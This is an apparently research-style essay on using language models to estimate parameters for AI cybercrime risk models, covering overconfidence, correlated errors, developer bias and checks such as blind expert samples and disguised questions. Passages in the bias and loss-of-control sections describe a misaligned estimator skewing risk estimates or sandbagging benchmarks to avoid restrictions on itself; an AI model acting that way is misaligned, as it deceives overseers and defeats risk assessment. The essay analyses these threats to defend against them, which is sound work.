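*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the same optimism on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success before trying, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Claude models seemed to be improving. In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine paid tasks in a row, chosen so that it could solve about half. The models saw the results of the tasks they accepted, but on average they still expected to succeed more than half the time.

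The problem has persisted in newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated their success rates on one set of command-line tasks by 13 and 38 percentage points. On a harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

Models overrate code from other companies' models as well as their own. When Kaddour and colleagues had models judge code across companies, the judges were overconfident in every combination. GPT rated its own code 23 points higher, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. A general tendency to overrate AI work would lead an estimator model to overstate the uplift, whereas critics fear it will understate it. Yet Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates of total risk than the human experts, so optimism about code evidently doesn't carry over simply to estimates about crime.

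Researchers disagree about whether a model has inside knowledge of itself that could make it a better judge. The usual test trains two models on the same record of the first model's behaviour, then checks whether the first predicts its own behaviour better than the second does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in two small models, and *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted which of their answers were correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible middle position, that models best predict models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself.

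For risk estimates, the quality of the evidence probably matters more than who reads it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the models had only an abstract description of the behaviour, and 0.19 when they saw their own measured history. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same history. Lorenz and Fritz's results fit this pattern, since their estimator models predicted other agents' scores well when given the agents' names and a table of measured results.

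An analyst can therefore reduce this error by putting measured results in the prompt and using an estimator unrelated to the model being assessed. Changing the instructions is less dependable. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, which lowered overconfidence by up to 15 points. But GPT's estimates fell about equally for correct and incorrect code, so the agent was no better at telling them apart.

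### One error at every stage

Both research teams used language models for much more than the final number.

| Stage | SaferAI | Lorenz and Fritz |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking BountyBench tasks by difficulty | A language model | Used SaferAI's tasks |
| Writing personas | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Adapted SaferAI's personas |
| Estimating parameters | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 |
| Summarising the first round | No second round | A language model |
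| Labelling the written reasons | – | A language model |

Some stages guard against random slips. SaferAI had a model rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty in four ways. The model scored each task separately, estimated how long a person would need for each, repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picked the hardest. The team merged the four lists with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its place in every list and ranks the tasks by total. If one list misplaces a task, the other three outweigh it. But if the model misunderstands the task, all four lists will probably misplace it, and merging them won't help.

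An outdated belief could affect every step of a study in this way. Suppose a model's training data come mostly from a period when AI agents lost track of long tasks, and newer agents no longer do. The model ranks long tasks as the hardest, and its analysis of an AI at a given level concludes that the AI would still fail at anything longer. From this analysis, it estimates a small uplift. Asked to criticise the estimate, it rates the figure as reasonable, and all five personas agree. A mediator running on the same model reports a consensus, and a model that labels the reasons records that the panel considered technical limits. The estimates may even rise consistently with the capability level, so they pass every check although the uplift is too low.

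Error rates can be much higher when successive checks miss the same mistakes. Suppose mistakes can be caught at three stages, and each stage misses 30% of them. If the misses are independent, only 2.7% of mistakes (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three stages, compared with 30% if every stage misses the same ones.

This can happen in practice. Most personas on two companies' models misread the ransom question in the same way, and one panel's second round reinforced the mistake. Lorenz and Fritz had human answers for comparison, but SaferAI's other eight scenarios had no human answers that could expose such a mistake.

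Some stages matter more than others, however. Replacing the personas changed the estimates only slightly, so it probably matters little that a language model wrote them. Lorenz and Fritz's labels came after the estimates and couldn't affect them. The difficulty ranking and the analysis of each task deserve more attention, because a mistake in either can affect every parameter tied to the benchmark. Murray and colleagues report in their methodology paper that experts' difficulty rankings agreed well with the model's. An expert could check the task analyses in the same way before the estimator model uses them.

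### What an interested party's answer is worth

Jackson and colleagues note that AI developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to present their systems' risks as low. These developers also train the estimator models. Even without intending to deceive anyone, a developer could move a model's estimates towards the baseline by training it to sound measured when it discusses AI.

The cyber studies don't show a clear company bias. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 estimated fewer gangs than the experts did, but its Opus 4.1 estimated 175, which is far more than the experts estimated and unlikely to result from a bias toward reassuring answers. But these are only two models, and the two research teams used different prompts.

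A misaligned estimator, meaning a model whose aims differ from those its developer intended, might also understate the risk from AI to avoid restrictions on itself or similar systems. Experiments have shown that some models can underperform on purpose and that recent models often recognise when they are being tested, but these results don't establish that any model has deliberately skewed a risk estimate.

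Bayes' rule shows how much such a bias would matter. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from a new system is high. An estimator model answers "low" in 90% of the cases where the risk really is low, and in 30% of the cases where it is high. After the answer "low", the chance that the risk is high is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 = 7.7%

Now suppose the model answers "low" in 80% of the high-risk cases, because it is biased or because it can't recognise them. The chance is then

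(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.88 = 18%

The analyst started at 20%, so this answer has told them almost nothing.

| "Low" answers when the risk is high | Chance of high risk after "low" | Chance of high risk after "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7% | 64% |
| 80% | 18% | 33% |

The biased model's warnings are still informative, since the answer "high" raises the chance that the risk is high from 20% to 33%. If the bias also made false alarms rarer, so that the model answered "high" in only 2% of low-risk cases instead of 10%, that answer would raise the chance to 71%. So an analyst who suspects a bias towards low answers should discount low answers much more than high ones.

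Nobody knows whether the true figure is 30% or 80%. Measuring it would take a set of cases in which the risk was known to be high. Accurate estimates of hidden benchmark scores don't resolve this uncertainty, because a model with a reason to mislead could answer those questions accurately and distort only the answers that affect decisions. An honest model that is poor at recognising danger could produce the same pattern.

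A misaligned model could also distort the estimate of its own risk by deliberately underperforming on the benchmark. Murray and colleagues warn that weak testing or deliberate underperformance would be a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk, because every risk model uses the same scores. Replacing the estimator model with human experts wouldn't solve this, because the analyst would still look up the experts' estimates for too low a capability level.

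### Which replies answer which claim

One reply is that human experts have interests too. A consultant who sells protection against ransomware may gain from high estimates, and an AI company's employee may gain from low ones. Experts also read many of the same incident reports. A possible bias is therefore not enough reason to reject language models, but this doesn't show that the two groups' biases are equally large or cancel out equally well. Nine experts with different employers may be biased in different directions, while five personas on one model share whatever bias that model has.

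Using models from several developers helps more with company bias and reduces the chance that a model is assessing a closely related model. If two estimator models had the error rates in the first row of the table and made their mistakes independently, two answers of "low" would reduce the chance of high risk to 2.7%. If the second model always repeated the first one's answer, the chance would stay at 7.7%. Real models fall between these two cases because their errors are correlated. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three companies' models predicted success or failure on each task before work began. They made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Using models from several developers also can't correct for an interest that the whole industry shares.

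Human review is the most direct way to address errors that pass through several stages, but its effectiveness depends on how it is done. SaferAI had a single expert review the uplift values for all nine scenarios, which Murray and colleagues say involved thousands of estimates. A reviewer with that much material can catch a wildly wrong figure but will probably accept one that is 30% too low. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that showing reviewers a finished baseline model may pull their judgement towards its figures, and the same could happen with uplift values.

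A blind sample would be a stronger check. The reviewer could estimate 50 randomly chosen parameters before seeing the model's answers. If the two differed only by chance, the model's estimate would be lower for about 25 parameters. It would be lower for 35 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so that result would indicate a consistent difference even if every estimate looked plausible. It wouldn't show whether the model or the reviewer was at fault, but a second reviewer from another background could help determine which.

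Researchers could also hide the purpose of the question. SaferAI's prompts describe criminals who use an AI. A researcher could instead ask how likely an attack step is to succeed if a gang has free help from a human contractor who can solve the same benchmark task. A model inclined to protect AI systems would have less reason to distort this answer. Consistently lower estimates for the AI than for the contractor could indicate bias, but they could also reflect an honest judgement that an AI with the same puzzle-solving skill is less versatile. Asking human experts both versions would show how large a difference to expect. The method suits single steps better than counts, because a gang can run many copies of an AI but can't copy a contractor. It doesn't address sincere mistakes, and a capable model may guess the purpose anyway.

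Jackson and colleagues recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight. They also report a view from a workshop that one organisation shouldn't both provide services to a developer and audit it. By the same reasoning, a developer's own model shouldn't be the only source of estimates in that developer's risk assessment.

### Cyber misuse and loss of control

The claim about interest matters much more for some risks than for others. In cyber misuse, criminals cause the harm, and the number of ransomware gangs depends on things like profits and policing, so the true answer has little to do with whether the estimator model is honest. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. That risk is high largely because models may be misaligned, and a misaligned estimator model is the kind most likely to give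 a false answer.

Suppose the analyst in the earlier example thinks there is a 25% chance that the estimator model is biased, so that it answers "low" in 80% of high-risk cases instead of 30%. For cyber misuse, the bias is about equally likely whether the risk is high or low, so the model answers "low" in 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 42.5% of high-risk cases. A "low" answer still reduces the chance of high risk from 20% to 10.6%.

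For loss of control, the extreme case is an estimator model that is biased whenever the risk is high. An answer of "low" then leaves the chance of high risk at 18%. If the model always answered "low" in high-risk cases, that answer would slightly raise the chance, to 22%, because an honest model occasionally answers "high" when the risk is low. In practice, an older or separately trained estimator model might be honest even if the assessed model is not. This is a reason to prefer estimator models with a different origin from the assessed model, even if they are somewhat less capable.

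An honest estimator model would also struggle to estimate the risk of loss of control. It would have to predict how AI systems behave when they have a chance to escape oversight, and the models in *Strangers to Themselves* predicted their own behaviour only moderately well even when they saw the exact test questions. There is also no history of loss-of-control events to compare the estimates with, and no baseline without AI.

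Murray and colleagues believe their methodology can extend to loss of control, although they have tested it in depth only on cybercrime. In the later discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the SaferAI team wrote that they were pursuing a "very different" and more qualitative approach for loss of control. That choice seems wise, at least until researchers can test whether an estimator model is honest on questions where it would have a reason to lie.

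## What can the estimates be used for, and how should they be checked?

SaferAI already uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the only source of uplift values for eight of its nine cybercrime scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help to rank risks and show the direction of change. Using the results this way is risky for some comparisons.

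### Eight scenarios without a human panel

The scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. The others are data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine risk models. The exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large firms, where narrow ranges helped lower the estimates. Expected harm rose the most for invoice fraud by email. The language model's rationale was that AI can already write personalised emails and collect information about targets. For large electricity networks, its rationale was that current AI helps little with sophisticated attacks, but that an AI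 able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks would probably help more.

Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each of the four factors contributed to the change. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. If AI triples the number of actors and doubles the chance of success, harm rises sixfold, and the number of actors accounts for log 3 / log 6, or 61%, of the rise. The largest contributor varied between scenarios, but it was never attempts per actor.

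Such comparisons are reliable only if the errors are about the same size everywhere, and they probably aren't. On the one scenario with human answers, Sonnet 4.5 came close to the experts on probabilities but often gave much lower counts. Suppose AI triples the number of attackers in one scenario and doubles the chance of success in another. A model that gets the probabilities right but halves the number of attackers with AI would report increases by factors of 1.5 and 2, which reverses the ranking. Low counts may also partly explain why attempts per actor never showed the largest increase.

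Using the estimates to compare defences within one scenario is safer. Suppose one measure halves the attackers' chance of breaking in and another cuts their chance of encrypting files by a quarter. In a model that multiplies its factors, the first measure halves expected harm and the second reduces it by a quarter, whether there are 27 gangs or 175. Jackson and colleagues treat it as a good sign when two risk models rank interventions in the same order, even if they disagree about yearly damage. It is a weaker sign when both models multiply the same factors, because the arithmetic alone then guarantees much of the agreement.

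### The two benchmarks in late 2026

Looking up a new system's score and reusing SaferAI's old estimates no longer works well for either benchmark.

Cybench has become too easy for the newest AI systems. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives first-attempt scores on 35 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89%, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all of them, so the benchmark can't distinguish Opus 4.6 from the stronger models that came later. SaferAI's highest capability level is also too low for current systems. It corresponds to the 38th of 42 tasks, ranked from easiest to hardest, and the question is about an AI that mostly fails at anything harder. Estimates at that level are better treated as lower bounds for today's models than as central estimates.

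BountyBench, by contrast, lacks new scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page covers ten AI systems. The public results that Lorenz and Fritz used in December 2025 also covered ten systems, built on models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An analyst relying on published scores today would set the Cybench parameters to the highest level and leave the BountyBench parameters at a 2025 level. The missing scores could matter a lot, because the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench difficulty than with Cybench difficulty.

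Even in 2025, the step from a score to a capability level was rough. The best system on BountyBench had found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in SaferAI's difficulty ranking. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113. Finding the 14 easiest flaws would give a total of 105, and finding the 15 easiest would give 120, so they treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest. It had found only two of those 14, and the other three flaws it found were much harder.

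The Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that static tests in general no longer capture how the leading systems behave in realistic settings. Jackson and colleagues see promise in open-ended tests that come closer to real conditions, such as the cyber ranges of the UK AI Security Institute. But a new test requires new estimates for every parameter that depends on it, and language models can supply these much faster than a human panel can.

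### People, forecasters or simulated experts

Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' report considered three sources for a risk model's parameters: specialists, good general forecasters and language models. Specialists give the most valid answers, but few of them know both their own field and AI. General forecasters might replace them for some questions, though participants doubted this would work for highly technical ones. Some participants objected that using language models was too new and untested, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether it works.

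The report makes the third option conditional on validation, human oversight and a structured process like the one used for people. It also recommends using several methods side by side. It ranks comparing estimator models above comparing prompts as a research priority, which fits the evidence that the choice of model changes the answers more than the persona does.

Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust a language model's estimate even if it is as accurate as an expert's. Some teams still rely on people, as the research organisation GovAI did for its risk model of AI-enabled computer worms. A named expert can defend an estimate to a regulator and explain what they took the question to mean. A language model's estimate has no such author, so its credibility depends on the record of how the researchers got it.

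How good the estimates need to be depends on the decision. The workshop report suggests that directional estimates may be enough to choose which defences to fund first, while a threshold that could stop a product's release needs cautious, upper-bound figures. Sonnet 4.5's low counts and narrow ranges make its estimates particularly unsuitable for such a threshold.

### Replacing experts or drafting for them

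Murray and colleagues defend replacing experts by arguing that an estimator model needs only to match human forecasters to be useful, because it can supply far more estimates for the same money. This argument is good when the alternative is no estimate, but weaker when a few human answers are available, because a thousand answers from one model can all share an error. Replacement therefore suits a first pass, such as deciding which scenarios to give to a human panel.

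Alternatively, the model can write a draft for experts to correct. This saves time, but the experts may anchor on the draft. Organisers can measure this effect by giving two random groups of experts different drafts. Suppose one group sees a draft of 20 gangs and answers 28 on average, while the other sees 60 and answers 40. The drafts differ by 40 and the answers by 12, so the draft has a weight of 12/40, or 0.3, in the experts' answers. The experts' own view is about 31 gangs, because 0.7 × 31.4 + 0.3 × 20 = 28. With only the second group, the organisers would have seen experts cut the draft by a third and might have concluded that the review was working well.

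An expert may catch a badly wrong figure, as SaferAI's reviewer did, but the danger of anchoring on the model's estimate is greater when the error looks plausible. The simplest protection is to collect the expert's number before showing them the model's draft. The model can still save time by summarising the evidence and listing arguments on both sides.

Jackson and colleagues also describe a different approach, AutoElicit, in which experts state what they know in ordinary language and a language model turns it into a probability distribution. Its developers tested it on structured prediction tasks such as clinical classification, where the questions are much less ambiguous than those about criminals.

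### Finding the questions that experts should answer

A language model can also fill in the whole risk model once, so that analysts can see which parameters deserve an expert's time. If the parameters are independent and multiply, the variances of their logarithms add up to the variance of the logarithm of total harm. Here is an invented example:

| Parameter | Standard deviation of the logarithm | Variance | Share of total |
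|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 0.8 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Attempts per actor | 0.4 | 0.16 | 17% |
| Damage per success | 0.3 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Chance of success | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4% |

If the logarithm of the total is roughly normal, its 90% range runs from the median divided by 4.9 to the median multiplied by 4.9. If experts could halve the standard deviation for the number of actors, that factor would fall to 3.0. Halving the standard deviation for the chance of success would only reduce it to 4.8, so asking experts about that parameter would be a poor use of their time.

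This method relies on the model's own ranges, so if the model gives a narrow range around a wrong value, the calculation will mark that parameter as unimportant. Murray and colleagues found in a related analysis that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so experts would not be able to skip any of them. But for most scenarios that result depends on Sonnet 4.5's ranges, which were probably too narrow.

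Disagreement between estimator models is a second useful signal for choosing which questions to put to experts. At the highest capability level, Opus 4.1's estimate was 6.5 times GPT-5.1's for the number of actors, 2.9 times for attempts, and 1.4 times for the ransom once the question was clear. On this evidence, experts who have time for only one question should estimate the number of actors.

### Rerunning a study when the evidence changes

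Workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. Jackson and colleagues list triggers such as a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, and the failure of one of the risk model's assumptions. To notice such a failure, analysts need a list that links each parameter to its assumptions and evidence.

Lorenz and Fritz tried such an update on the sea-level study. They gave a fresh GPT-5.1 panel measurements of how much each ice sheet had added to sea level after 2018 beyond its trend from 2000 to 2010. The excess was 0.1 mm for Greenland up to 2023, and 0.1 mm for West Antarctica and 0.2 mm for East Antarctica up to 2020. Each figure was smaller than its margin of error, so the measurements showed no clear departure from the earlier trend.

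The panel's medians fell by 11–28%, with the median for 2300 on the higher warming path falling from 1,178 to 941 mm. A fall makes sense if the panel had expected ice loss to speed up by now. The size of the fall is harder to justify, because a few years of data are weak evidence about 2300. Lorenz and Fritz present the rerun as a demonstration that a panel can take in new observations, and they don't claim that the size of the fall is right.

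GPT-5.1 may also have been trained on some of the evidence already. The Antarctic figures were published in 2023, and the model's training data run to September 2024. If the training data included the figures, the fall shows how much the model responds to seeing them in the prompt, and the update may have counted them twice.

Two more runs would make the result easier to interpret. One would repeat the original instructions to show how much the medians vary by chance. The other would give the panel invented measurements well above the trend, which should raise the medians. If the medians fell again, the panel would be reacting to the presence of measurements rather than their content. A full run of the sea-level study on GPT-5.1 cost $17 and took 24 minutes, so there is little reason to publish an updated estimate without such controls.

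### Correcting the model with a sample of human answers

Experts can also answer a random sample of the questions, and analysts can use the sample to correct the rest. If experts answer *n* questions, with human answers *h*ᵢ and model answers *m*ᵢ, the average log ratio is

*b* = (1/*n*) × the sum of ln(*h*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

and the corrected value for any other question is the model's answer times *e*ᵇ. Logarithms treat an answer that is half as large as the experts' and one that is twice as large as equal and opposite errors.

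Lorenz and Fritz's first-round means for the ransomware study show how this could work. They cover two counts at the lowest and highest capability levels, but they are not a random sample.

| Question | Experts | GPT-5.1 | Experts / GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Experts / Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors, lowest level | 22 | 12 | 1.83 | 17 | 1.29 |
| Actors, highest level | 52 | 27 | 1.93 | 176 | 0.30 |
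| Attempts, lowest level | 354 | 218 | 1.62 | 220 | 1.61 |
| Attempts, highest level | 524 | 312 | 1.68 | 970 | 0.54 |

Suppose the experts had answered every question in the table except the number of actors at the highest level. For GPT-5.1, the other three log ratios average 0.54, which gives a correction factor of 1.71. This raises its estimate from 27 to 46, much closer to the experts' 52. For Opus 4.1, the other three log ratios nearly cancel out, so the factor is only 1.04. This raises its estimate from 176 to 183, slightly further from 52. Opus 4.1's answers are too low at the lowest capability level and too high at the highest, so they need a separate correction for each level.

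Probabilities and count quantities also need separate corrections. GPT-5.1's four ratios together give a factor of 1.76, which would turn a 65% chance of success into an impossible 114%. A factor averaged over both kinds of question would also fail. The ransomware panel answered 30 questions about probabilities and 20 about counts and sums of money. If the probabilities needed no correction and the other quantities needed a factor of 1.76, the pooled factor would be 1.25. Applying it would raise an accurate probability of 85% to 107%, while the corrected counts would still be 29% too low and the product of two of them 49% too low.

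For probabilities, analysts can apply the same method to the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), which have no upper limit. If the experts estimate 66% and the model estimates 60%, their odds are 1.94 and 1.5, a ratio of 1.29. For a model estimate of 90%, multiplying by this ratio raises the odds from 9 to 11.6 and the probability to 92%.

The number of human answers needed depends on how much the log ratios vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5, ten answers determine the correction to within a factor of about 1.4, and forty to within about 1.2. Five count questions from each of SaferAI's eight remaining scenarios would supply the forty. Individual corrected values would still typically be off by as much as the ratios vary, so analysts should widen the ranges to match.

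The experts have to answer without seeing the model's figures, and the organisers have to choose the questions at random. If the organisers choose questions where the model looks wrong, the correction will be too large. The method only adjusts the model's estimates to match the experts', so if experts overestimate how much AI helps criminals, the corrected values will also be too high.

### What a report should disclose

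A reader can judge a language model's estimate only with a record of how the researchers obtained it:

| Item | What it allows a reader to check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, its training cutoff and the date of the run | Whether the model could have seen published answers, and whether a newer one gives different results |
| Full prompts, including personas and baseline values | Whether the wording was ambiguous or pushed the answer in one direction |
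| All runs, including discarded ones | Whether the researchers kept the results they preferred |
| Each panelist's first-round answer | How much the panel disagreed before discussion |
| Search access and the pages retrieved | Whether the model looked up the answer |
| Human checks | Who reviewed which estimates, whether they saw the model's figure first, and what they changed |

Researchers can easily leave discarded runs out of their reports. Lorenz and Fritz spent about $530 on the runs they report and about $1,200 on the whole project, including preliminary and discarded runs. This is not improper, because researchers have to test their prompts. But if they try several prompts and keep the one whose answers look most sensible, their own expectations influence the estimate. A short log of what they tried and why they dropped it would let readers judge how much this selection affected the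 result.

Full publication also has drawbacks, because detailed attack scenarios could help criminals and published answers can contaminate later tests. Participants in the workshop favoured several levels of access, with general findings open to everyone and detailed scenarios and parameters available to trusted technical bodies. Researchers who withhold part of the record for these reasons can deposit that part with an independent evaluator and state in the public report who holds it and who may see it.
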